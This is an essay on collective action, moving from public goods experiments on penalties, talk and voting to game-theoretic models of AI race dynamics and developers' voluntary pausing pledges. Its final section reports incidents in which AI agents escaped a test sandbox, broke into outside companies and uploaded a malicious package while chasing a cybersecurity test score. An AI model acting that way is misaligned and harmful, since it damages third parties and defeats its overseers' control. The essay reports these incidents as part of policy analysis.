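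A union could instead bargain only for its members, which would end both the free riding and the compulsion. But it would then lose its right to represent the whole workplace, and an employer who wanted to weaken it could give nonmembers the same raise.

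## What experiments show about penalties, talk and voting

Laboratory experiments can separate people's motives, whereas membership figures can't show why people pay their union dues. Researchers set the payoffs, keep the players anonymous, and then add penalties, conversation or a vote to see what changes. Most of these experiments use the public goods game, in which each player divides some money between himself and a group project.

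### The game and what people do in it

In a common version, four players each receive 20 tokens, which they can exchange for cash at the end. Each decides how many to give to the project and keeps the rest. Every token given pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who gave nothing. A player who gives a token therefore loses 0.6, while the other three gain 1.2 between them.

| One player's choice | If the other three keep everything | If the other three give everything |
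|---|---|---|
| He keeps all 20 tokens | 20 | 44 |
| He gives all 20 tokens | 8 | 32 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with incentives close to those in the nine-hours example. In that example, a worker who goes home on time when the others do loses 0.61 units, and his workmates gain about 1 unit in total.

Players who care only about their own earnings should give nothing. This is still true over several rounds if they know which round is the last. Everyone will keep everything in that round, so nobody has any future cooperation to lose by keeping everything in the round before, and so on back to the first.

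Real players give much more than this at first. Ostrom (2000), in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, reported that they typically contribute 40 to 60 percent of their tokens in the first round. But contributions fall as the game goes on, and in a survey of 12 experiments, 73 percent of the 1,042 players gave nothing in the final round. The view that people break an agreement whenever they gain by it therefore describes these groups fairly well only by the end of the game.

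Ostrom described an experiment in which experienced players knew they would play 10, 40 or 60 rounds, and contributions fell more slowly in the longer games. If contributions fell only because players were learning that keeping their tokens earns them more, the length of the game shouldn't matter.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, gave a better explanation, which is that many people want to give slightly less than others give. If everyone gives 80 percent of the previous round's average, a group that starts at 10 tokens each will be down to 1.3 by the tenth round, and a group that starts at 20 will be down to 2.7. This only partly supports the view that people mainly need assurance. These players give more when they expect others to give, but their contributions would decline even if they all started out fully confident in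 each other.

### Paying to punish

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had 112 students play the four-player game for ten rounds with penalties and ten without. In the rounds with penalties, players saw what each of the others had given and could then pay to assign them penalty points. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10 percent. The first point against someone cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points against the same person cost 30.

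If three players give everything and the fourth gives nothing, one punishment point from each of the three cuts his earnings from 44 to 30.8, which is less than the 32 he would have earned by giving everything too. But by Olson's reasoning, each of the three should leave the punishing to the other two. In some sessions the researchers also reshuffled the groups after every round, so a punisher could expect almost no benefit even if the free rider started giving.

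Players punished anyway, and contributions rose sharply. The table gives the average number of tokens contributed, out of 20.

| Groups | Rounds | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled every round | All ten | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Reshuffled every round | Last | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same four players throughout | All ten | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same four players throughout | Last | 3.2 | 18.2 |

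Without penalties, repeated dealings helped. Players who stayed together gave twice as much as players in reshuffled groups, but they still finished at 3.2 tokens. This is a harsh test of Taylor's theory, because everyone knew when the game would end and nobody could link a contribution to the same player from one round to the next. But the result illustrates a weakness of threatening to stop cooperating, which is that carrying out the threat hurts the whole group. When players could penalize only the offender, most groups reached nearly full contributions.

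Contributions also jumped in the first round in which penalties were available, before anyone had used them. Players apparently expected others to punish, and they were right. When groups stayed together, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 penalty points on average and so lost about two thirds of his earnings.

Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger. They compared it with the British miners' strike of 1984, when mining communities expelled strikebreakers from football teams, bands and choirs. Anger at free riders helps answer the earlier question of who would enforce an agreement, since it leads some people to do so even at a loss.

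### Talk without penalties

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) takes its title from Hobbes and tests his claim. The players shared a resource they could overuse, as fishermen can overuse a fishery. Some groups could talk but not punish, some could punish but not talk, and some could talk once and then punish in later rounds. No outsider enforced their agreements. Unlike Fehr and Gächter's players, they didn't know how many rounds they would play and could build reputations, so they also had selfish reasons to cooperate.

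In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) summarized laboratory experiments on shared resources. Anonymous players who can't communicate take too much. Letting them talk reduces overuse and raises their joint earnings, although in theory it should have no effect. Talk seems to reduce even outright theft, which Mill compared to breaking the nine-hour day. In a game that let players steal from one another, average theft fell by more than half once they could communicate.

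Talking face to face raises cooperation much more than sending promises through a computer. According to Ostrom, players use the conversation to work out the best joint plan, extract promises, and tell each other off when contributions fall short, rather than to trick each other into cooperating. Telling someone off is a penalty of the kind Mill had in mind when he said that opinion might replace law, so experiments on talk don't show that people keep agreements out of confidence alone.

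Talk can even work better than fines. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* describes an experiment with a resource whose costs and benefits didn't rise in proportion to players' actions, which is more realistic than a fixed return of 0.4 per token. Letting players fine each other raised neither cooperation nor the yield, whether or not they could also talk, and talk worked significantly better.

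### Choosing to live under penalties

In a 2006 study, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach had 84 players, in seven groups of 12, play 30 rounds. Before each round, every player chose between a community where members could pay to reward or fine each other and one where they couldn't. Each token spent on a fine took three tokens from its target.

Only 37 percent of participants chose the community with fines in the first round, but 93 percent did in the last. By then its members were giving an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens, compared with 3.2 in the other community. They also earned 51.4 tokens a round, compared with 41.9.

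In 2023, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 players in seven European laboratories (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*). In five of the laboratories, the original result met all their tests. In Oxford, only 64 percent of players ended up in the community with fines, and in both Oxford and Warsaw, its members' higher earnings could have been due to chance. But the community without penalties did not come out ahead at the end in any laboratory.

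Before round five of the original experiment, however, members of the community with fines earned less than the others, 36.7 tokens a round against 42.6. Lo Iacono and colleagues found the same pattern in all seven laboratories. A group that judged penalties by the first few rounds would have dropped them. Enforcement didn't need everyone's help, since only about a fifth of the high contributors punished low ones.

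These results suggest that people will accept penalties voluntarily once they have seen both systems in use. However, a player who stayed in the penalty-free community got nothing from the other community's project, whereas Mill's worker and the newcomer among the South London drapers could both gain from an agreement without joining it. In this respect, the experiment is closer to Ostrom's villages, which could keep outsiders off the mountain.

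### Penalties that make things worse

Even in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, players occasionally punished someone who had given more than average. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter found much more of this when people in 16 cities around the world played the game (*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, 2008). In some cities players punished only those who gave little, but in others they punished high contributors as heavily as low ones. In some places this cancelled the effect of penalties on cooperation. Punishment of high contributors was more common in countries where the rule of law was weak. Revenge is one likely motive, since a player who has just paid a fine can guess that a generous player imposed it.

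Even well-aimed penalties take tokens from both the punisher and the person punished. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues ran the largest test of whether penalties are worth that loss, reported in the 2025 preprint *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. They recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of the game at once, including the number of players (2 to 20), the number of rounds (1 to 30), and whether players could chat. They ran the experiment in two waves, testing each version with and without penalties.

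In the first wave, penalties raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of players' tokens but lowered earnings. On a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody gives anything and 1 is what it earns if everyone gives everything, average earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63. In the second wave they fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop that could just about be chance. The effect varied widely between versions in the second wave, with penalties cutting earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one and raising them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

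The average may be disappointing partly because these players gave so much without penalties. Fehr and Gächter's reshuffled groups gave less than a fifth of their tokens without them, so they had much more to gain.

Alsobay and colleagues then built a statistical model to predict how well groups with penalties would do. Whether the players could talk affected the predictions more than any other factor, and talk always improved the predicted result. Longer games made penalties work better only when players could talk. The ratio between what a fine cost the punisher and what it cost the target made hardly any difference to the predictions. The model also predicted the results better than any of the 553 people who tried, including 53 academics, which is a reason to doubt confident claims that a particular system of fines will help a particular group.

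The results support the warning that enforcement can do more harm than the problem it solves. But the players in these games could fine anyone for any reason. An inspector who may fine only those who run a mill after six o'clock has far less opportunity to punish out of spite, though he may take bribes. The experiments therefore support rules about who may punish whom, like Castellón's, more than they support having no penalties.

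### Voting for a rule

Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman asked in *Institutions and Behavior* (2010) whether a rule works better when people have voted for it. Their players voted on whether to add a fine to a prisoner's dilemma, and a computer then decided at random whether to follow the vote or make the choice itself. They used this design because groups that vote for a penalty may contain more cooperative people, which would make a simple comparison with groups that had to accept one misleading.

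Players cooperated more when the vote had introduced the fine than when the computer had imposed the same fine. This was true even among players who had voted for the fine, so the difference didn't arise only because cooperative people vote for fines.

The fine turned the game into an assurance game. It was just large enough that cheating a cooperative partner was no longer profitable, but a player who expected his partner to cheat still did better by cheating too. The vote may therefore have worked partly by showing players that most of the group wanted to cooperate. If so, the union-shop ballots may have reassured workers in the same way, as well as making everyone pay.

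This gives some support to Mill's proposal that workers should consent to a law that binds them. It also suggests that an identical law might work less well if Parliament imposed it without asking them. But the fine was the same size for everyone and nobody could escape it, so the experiment did not test whether a vote could replace a penalty.

### From a dozen players to a whole trade

The stakes in these experiments are low. Fehr and Gächter's students earned an average of $34 for about two hours, including $12.50 for turning up. Ostrom thought that larger sums didn't change the general pattern, but most of her evidence came from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. When players in Indonesia had up to three months' wages at stake, 56 percent of proposers still offered between 40 and 50 percent. But a proposer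 has a selfish reason to be fair, since he gets nothing if the other player refuses, and a worker deciding whether to stay for the tenth hour has no such reason.

The difference in group size is probably more serious. If one player in the four-player game keeps all his tokens while the others give theirs, each of the others loses 8 tokens, a quarter of what they would have had. If one man stays late in a trade of 1,000, each of his workmates loses about 0.001 units out of 10. It is hard to imagine anyone paying to punish him out of anger over the money. The miners of 1984 show that people in a large group can be furious with free riders, but they knew who the strikebreakers were and sang in the same choirs as them. The online experiments stopped at 20 players, and Lo Iacono and colleagues left open whether larger groups would sustain cooperation more or less easily.

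Talk is also likely to be much less effective in a large trade. A group of twelve can get a promise from every member face to face, but in a meeting of a thousand workers, most will only listen, and nobody will notice who stayed silent.

Players in the laboratory also get information that people in real trades have to pay for. In Fehr and Gächter's rounds with penalties, a computer told everyone what each of the others had contributed, for free and without mistakes. Castellón's farmers had to pay guards for such information, and the early factory inspectors often couldn't get it at all.

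## Whether AI developers face the same problem

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic, agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Both men run frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes their remarks as a sign that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same. Hassabis and Amodei risked little by making these remarks, as did the shopkeepers who told Lubbock's canvassers that they wanted to close early.

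In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that long working hours and the AI race have the same mathematical structure. He lists five conditions: there are several independent players, each has a choice that harms the others, the harmful choice is everyone's dominant strategy, all would be better off if nobody made it, and enforcement is difficult. These conditions describe a prisoner's dilemma without an enforcer. The third condition, that the harmful choice is dominant, is doubtful for AI developers, because a company may not want to race if racing could destroy it.

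### How the risk changes the game

Whether AI developers face the same problem depends heavily on how risky unsafe development is, as a simple game shows. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) both use a race in which two companies choose each round whether to develop safely, which moves them 1 step forward, or unsafely, which moves them 1.5 steps. The race lasts nine rounds on average.

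In each round, both companies earn 1 if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. Companies that tie split a prize of 100. Two companies that are always safe therefore get 59 each, and two that are always unsafe get 68 each, so these payoffs alone give them no reason to prefer safety. But a company that is always unsafe also has some chance of losing everything. Once that chance exceeds about 13 percent, both would do better if both were safe.

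Suppose the company that finishes first takes the whole prize, nobody gets the prize if that company's system fails, and each company must be either always safe or always unsafe.

| One company's choice | Its chance of losing everything | If its rival is safe | If its rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | None | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 30 percent | 85.1 | 47.6 |
| Always unsafe | 60 percent | 48.6 | 27.2 |

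At a 30 percent risk, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, since each does better by being unsafe whatever the other does. At 60 percent, they are in an assurance game, because a company that expects its rival to be safe does better by being safe too. People who disagree about which game AI developers are playing may therefore just disagree about how large the risk is. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, argue that states face a "trust dilemma" (an assurance game) because racing makes a great-power war or a loss of control over AI more likely.

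In this game, an unsafe company endangers only itself. Most of the worry about AI concerns disasters that would also hurt careful companies and people outside the race.

### Racing to be first

Formal work on AI races largely starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report that later became a journal article (2016). In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to the others, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

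If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. By lowering its safety slightly, by ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The two effects balance when

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if μ is at least en.

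With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, every team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Each team's expected payoff is 0.08, but it would be 0.2 if all the teams were fully safe. This is a collective action problem, and it gets worse as more teams join.

Surprisingly, knowledge can make the race more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster for the same values of μ and e.

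| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 percent | 60 percent |
| Only their own capability | 33 percent | 67 percent |
| Every team's capability | 42 percent | 67 percent |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. If every team's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions when a rival is close behind. Halving the enmity between teams reduces the two-team risks from 33 and 42 percent to 19 and 23 percent.

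There are exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little. Extra teams can also reduce the risk slightly when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because a weak team that gambled is then less likely to win. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors make a race more dangerous. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share of it goes to speed. Above a certain market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, even though the expected value of achieving it is negative. One reason is that a firm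 that stays out still suffers if a rival causes a disaster.

### What helps companies cooperate

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety levels once and can't make agreements. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* what would make companies more willing to cooperate, by which they meant maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety and related work. Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI at the time.

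Let a be a company's payoff if both it and its rival cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if only its rival cooperates, and d if neither does. If it thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Each term gives one way to make cooperation more likely:

- High trust: the company is more confident that its rival will cooperate (p).
- Shared upside: both gain more when both cooperate (a).
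- Low exposure: a company loses less by cooperating alone (b).
- Low advantage: a company gains less by taking advantage of a rival's cooperation (c).
- Shared downside: both do worse when neither cooperates (d).

By this calculation, a mill worker had to be 94 percent sure that his workmates would go home early before doing so himself. A strike fund would have reduced his loss if they stayed, and a fine for staying late would have reduced the advantage of breaking the agreement.

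Askell and colleagues thought that cooperation would be harder if the leading companies were closely matched, or if some of them underestimated the danger. Companies might also be unable to tell whether a rival was keeping its word, because safety work comes in degrees and an agreement to develop AI "responsibly" doesn't make clear how much is required. Repeated dealings should help companies cooperate, but they would help less if one sudden advance put a company years ahead of everyone else.

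They also doubted their own assumption that being first is valuable. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If entering later is usually better in AI, companies have much less reason to cut corners on safety.

### Two firms that watch each other

In September 2026, Amodei called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would do this without a government forcing them to.

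Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the safety level. Above that level, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's own capability raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers it at the smaller rate β.

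The risk of disaster may grow as the leader gets further above the safety level, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety level worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual risk.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, a firm that slows down moves at speed 1/2 instead of 1 and loses (1 − g)α, or 1, in profit growth from its own capability. If its rival slows down too, the rival's progress does (1 − g)β, or 0.5, less damage to the firm, so the firm's net loss is (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5. If the rival keeps racing, the firm loses the full 1. In return, a firm that slows down at the safety level avoids the hazard, at least while it is still ahead.

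There are therefore three cases:

- If the effective hazard is below 0.5, both firms racing is an equilibrium, and they can't sustain permanent pacing from a level start.
- If it is between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above 1, pacing is an equilibrium but universal racing isn't, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

At an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, two firms that start level at the safety threshold get 0.4 each by pacing and about 0.345 each by racing, measured relative to their initial profit, so both prefer to pace. If one firm has a small lead and its rival will race regardless, the leader gets 0.3396 by pacing until its rival catches up and then racing again, and 0.3448 by racing from the start. Racing from the start is worth only about 1.5 percent more, but that is enough to make the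 leader race.

These payoffs become a prisoner's dilemma if the firms can't respond to each other. Suppose each had to choose one speed forever, with a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever either firm was above the safety level.

| One firm's permanent choice | If its rival paces | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It races | 0.417 | 0.345 |
| It paces | 0.400 | 0.256 |

Racing is the dominant strategy here, but the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can avoid a race because each sees immediately when the other speeds up. If both threaten to race forever after any breach, the payoff from breaking the agreement falls from 0.417 to 0.345, which is less than the 0.4 a firm gets by continuing to pace. This is Taylor's argument about repeated dealings, applied to firms that could destroy each other's business.

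It has the same weakness as the folk theorem, since both pacing and racing can be stable, and a firm that expects the others to race should race too. Pacing also depends on where the firms start. If safety is far behind, waiting for it to catch up means giving up so much growth, and facing danger for so long, that the firms keep racing.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the two cutoffs would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, because the firms would have less speed to give up. Greater patience also helps sustain pacing when the risk grows with the distance above safety, since the worst dangers of a race come later.

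### Models that rivals can't see

An AI company can train a model and use it internally for months before rivals learn what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, a firm that has broken the agreement builds a lead that its rival can't prevent, and it keeps that lead even though the rival may race once it finds out.

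If the effective hazard is too low to support pacing even without a lag, pacing fails whatever the lag. If the hazard is above 1, pacing can hold with any lag. In between, pacing holds only if the lag is short enough, provided the hazard never rises above 1 at any distance from safety. With the figures above, the longest tolerable lag is about 0.61 time units at a constant hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. If a time unit is ten years, the first lag is about six years and the second about ten and a half months. These are not estimates for real companies, but they show how quickly secrecy can undermine an agreement when the firms have only a little to gain from it.

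Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting outsiders track their internal models. Their analysis may understate the problem, because it assumes that an AI model poses no danger until the company deploys it.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information usually made races more dangerous. But in their model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose once, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms also learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. Real companies would learn about both their rivals' capabilities and their actions from an inspection. Inspections would therefore make secret racing harder, but they could also tempt a leader to race by revealing that a rival was close behind.

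In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find another way information can backfire when a firm that stops can't start again. Each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. The outcome depends partly on trust, meaning a firm's confidence that its rival isn't the kind that will never stop. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make early stopping harder to sustain, because it makes waiting for confirmation more attractive. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is fast enough. If trust is low enough, both firms race until the disaster happens.

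### What the two-firm model leaves out

Both models have only two firms. Fudenberg and Koh say that one result in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms if each can see the others stop, but real developers also have to worry about new companies entering the race.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the firms also agree on how likely a disaster is. Suppose one firm puts the constant hazard at 0.9 and the other puts it at 0.4. The second firm values racing at 0.417 and pacing at 0.4, so it will race. The first firm can't dissuade it by threatening to race too, since the second firm wants that outcome. AI companies have no agreed way to measure the risk, so disagreement about it may be a bigger obstacle than temptation.

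The model's most important omission is harm to the public, because the only loss it counts is the firms' lost profit. If both firms correctly believed that the hazard was 0.4, they would race, despite a 33 percent chance of disaster within one time unit of going above the safety level. They would have no collective action problem, because racing would be better for both of them, though it might not be better for the people they endangered. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they cared about these people too.

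### Developers compared with workers

The small number of frontier developers should make cooperation easier. In Olson's terms, they are probably an intermediate group, in which the others would notice if one member stopped contributing. The leaders of a few companies can also talk face to face, which raised cooperation in laboratory experiments.

But one defector can do much more damage among AI developers than among Mill's workers. When nine tenths of Mill's workers keep to nine hours, they are still better off than under the old ten-hour day. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most capable firm. If the same were true of ten developers, the risk could be as high with nine slowing down and one racing as with all ten racing. The developers are more like the South London drapers, whose agreement to close early collapsed after one newcomer stayed open.

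An AI developer's breach may be invisible to its rivals for months. Even once they discover it, they may not agree that it was a breach, because somebody has to judge how far the company's capabilities have moved ahead of its safety work. Breaches of shop and factory hours were easier to detect. Drapers could see a rival's lit window, and a factory inspector needed only a clock to find a mill running late.

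Developers have more at stake than workers, both when they pace alone and when they race. A worker who leaves after nine hours while everyone else stays gets 5 percent less than if he had stayed. In the example of permanent speeds, a firm that paces alone gets 26 percent less than if it had raced. Askell and colleagues would call this high exposure. The worker can also change his mind the next day, while a developer may never recover a lost lead. But a general ten-hour day only leaves workers where they started, whereas racing may end the developers' business. That is why developers may be in an assurance game if the risk is high enough to frighten them.

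The comparison is weakest on who would be harmed. Mill's nine-hours law was meant to help the same workers it would bind. An AI disaster could hurt billions of people who never joined the race and would have earned none of the profits. A law to protect them wouldn't need the developers' consent, just as a law against theft doesn't need the consent of thieves. Even if the developers agree on a pace, it may be too fast for everyone else.

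### Whether slowing down is the mistake

An agreement among AI developers could harm their customers, as a cartel does. Askell and colleagues note that a price war is a collective action problem for sellers but mostly good for buyers. Competition between AI developers may likewise bring people better and cheaper products sooner, and an agreement to slow down would delay any benefits of those products, including medical ones. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out both these public benefits and the harms.

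Some critics also suspect the companies' motives. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. The formal work gives them some reason to worry. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances. Either would leave fewer companies in control of a powerful technology, a drawback that is not reflected in disaster probabilities or profits.

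These objections are strong if the risk is small, and in that case Fudenberg and Koh's firms would also prefer to race. But cheaper products are poor compensation for a large risk. Askell and colleagues accept that customers can push companies towards safety by refusing to buy dangerous products, as they do in other industries. However, customers can't easily tell how safe an AI system is before something goes wrong, and people who aren't customers can't apply this pressure.

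Another argument is that, although racing is dangerous, slowing down would only hand the lead to someone worse. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes this as the usual answer to people who ask why companies keep building AI that they think could kill everyone. The rival is often a country. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a race between the United States and China, and Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to that race too.

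The argument is sound if the rival will race regardless and the hazard isn't high enough to make slowing alone worthwhile. A more careful developer might also do some good by staying ahead, a possibility left out of Fudenberg and Koh's model because its firms are equally dangerous at the same level of capability. But each side's belief that the other won't slow down may be what keeps both racing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, fear of the other side winning, which they call enmity, also makes the race more dangerous. When μ = 1 and two teams know nothing about their own or each other's capability, the chance of disaster is zero at an enmity of 0.5 and 50 percent at an enmity of 1.

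## How far AI developers have held back without a binding rule

No law limits how fast a frontier developer may improve its models, so any steps the companies have taken to slow down have been voluntary. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some work after accidents with their own systems, and several developers had made promises that depended on what their rivals did. Anthropic had also delayed a large training run, although it reported no accident as the reason and had no promise from anyone else. Of these steps, only the delayed training run is hard to explain if the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma.

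### Early promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine more companies joined later. In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, the average was a little over half, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their weights. Some of those 11 may have had good security without disclosing it, but rivals deciding whether to trust them had only the same public information as the researchers.

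At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. But each company set its own level and could change it later.

Anthropic had already changed a promise of this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied more capable models to stronger safeguards, and Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025, when it had set capability thresholds for the fourth but not the detailed tests it had promised to give early warning of them. A spokesperson said the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The lapse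 was fairly small, but nobody outside the company could have penalized it for this lapse or a larger one.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. The condition is understandable, since a company that pauses with a rival just behind it may lose its place without making the world safer. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader also has more reason to cut its precautions when a rival is close, so the new policy no longer requires a pause in the situation where the modeled danger is greatest.

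Other developers had similar clauses. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

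These clauses would suit a company in an assurance game, which wants to be careful if others are too. They would equally suit a company in a prisoner's dilemma, which can promise to be careful as long as everyone else is and count on someone else's carelessness to release it from the promise. The clauses also make it easier for one careless company to undo everyone's restraint. If it releases a dangerous model, a second company may relax its rules in response, and a third can then cite both. The South London drapers gave up early closing in much the same way.

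On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did so, which a software blogger called "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will" in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The description is fair in that the pledge didn't require Anthropic to slow down at the time, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would have broken the pledge if the others had agreed.

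### What the employees asked for

In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes it as asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but didn't ask anyone to stop yet. They said every company and country faced pressure against slowing down alone.

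Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior people at Google DeepMind and Meta. Their signatures are good evidence that people inside the companies saw a collective action problem, but weaker evidence of which kind. People in an assurance game would have signed the same statement as people in a classic prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios called it. The signatories also took little risk with their employers, at least at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording.

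Some signatories added comments, which show less agreement than Mill assumed among his workers. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one after a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the tools wouldn't become excessive. A rule that forced companies to slow down might therefore overrule some of the people who had asked for the tools to do so.

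### Pauses after accidents

That same month, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two companies, Modal Labs and the AI model host Hugging Face. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. In *Path to Astra*, a September post, OpenAI reported that it had stopped some of the training on its latest models for two weeks and had held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

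Anthropic's models had also broken into other organizations' systems during tests, and one of them uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

Self-interest alone can lead a company to stop after an accident like this. Its systems had attacked other firms, which could bring lawsuits and frighten customers, and continuing without a fix would risk a worse accident. For a few weeks after an accident, racing may not be the company's dominant strategy.

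A company would give up racing altogether only if the danger were much larger. In the race game from the last section, where the winner takes the whole prize, a company that is always safe gets only 5.4 against an unsafe rival. If it is always unsafe too, it gets 68 multiplied by its chance of avoiding disaster. It would choose safety only if it put its own risk of losing everything above about 92 percent. A company loses far less by stopping for a two-week repair than by giving up the race, so a much smaller risk can justify the repair.

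OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting both training and testing of its most capable models. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, cited this pause in arguing for shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. They said it had put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, and that OpenAI had acted without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based on TechCrunch's coverage, connects the pause with a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent got access to a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI may well have lost ground by stopping, and it seems to have needed assurance about other developers, but it also had a fault of its own to fix.

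### Amodei's essay and the replies

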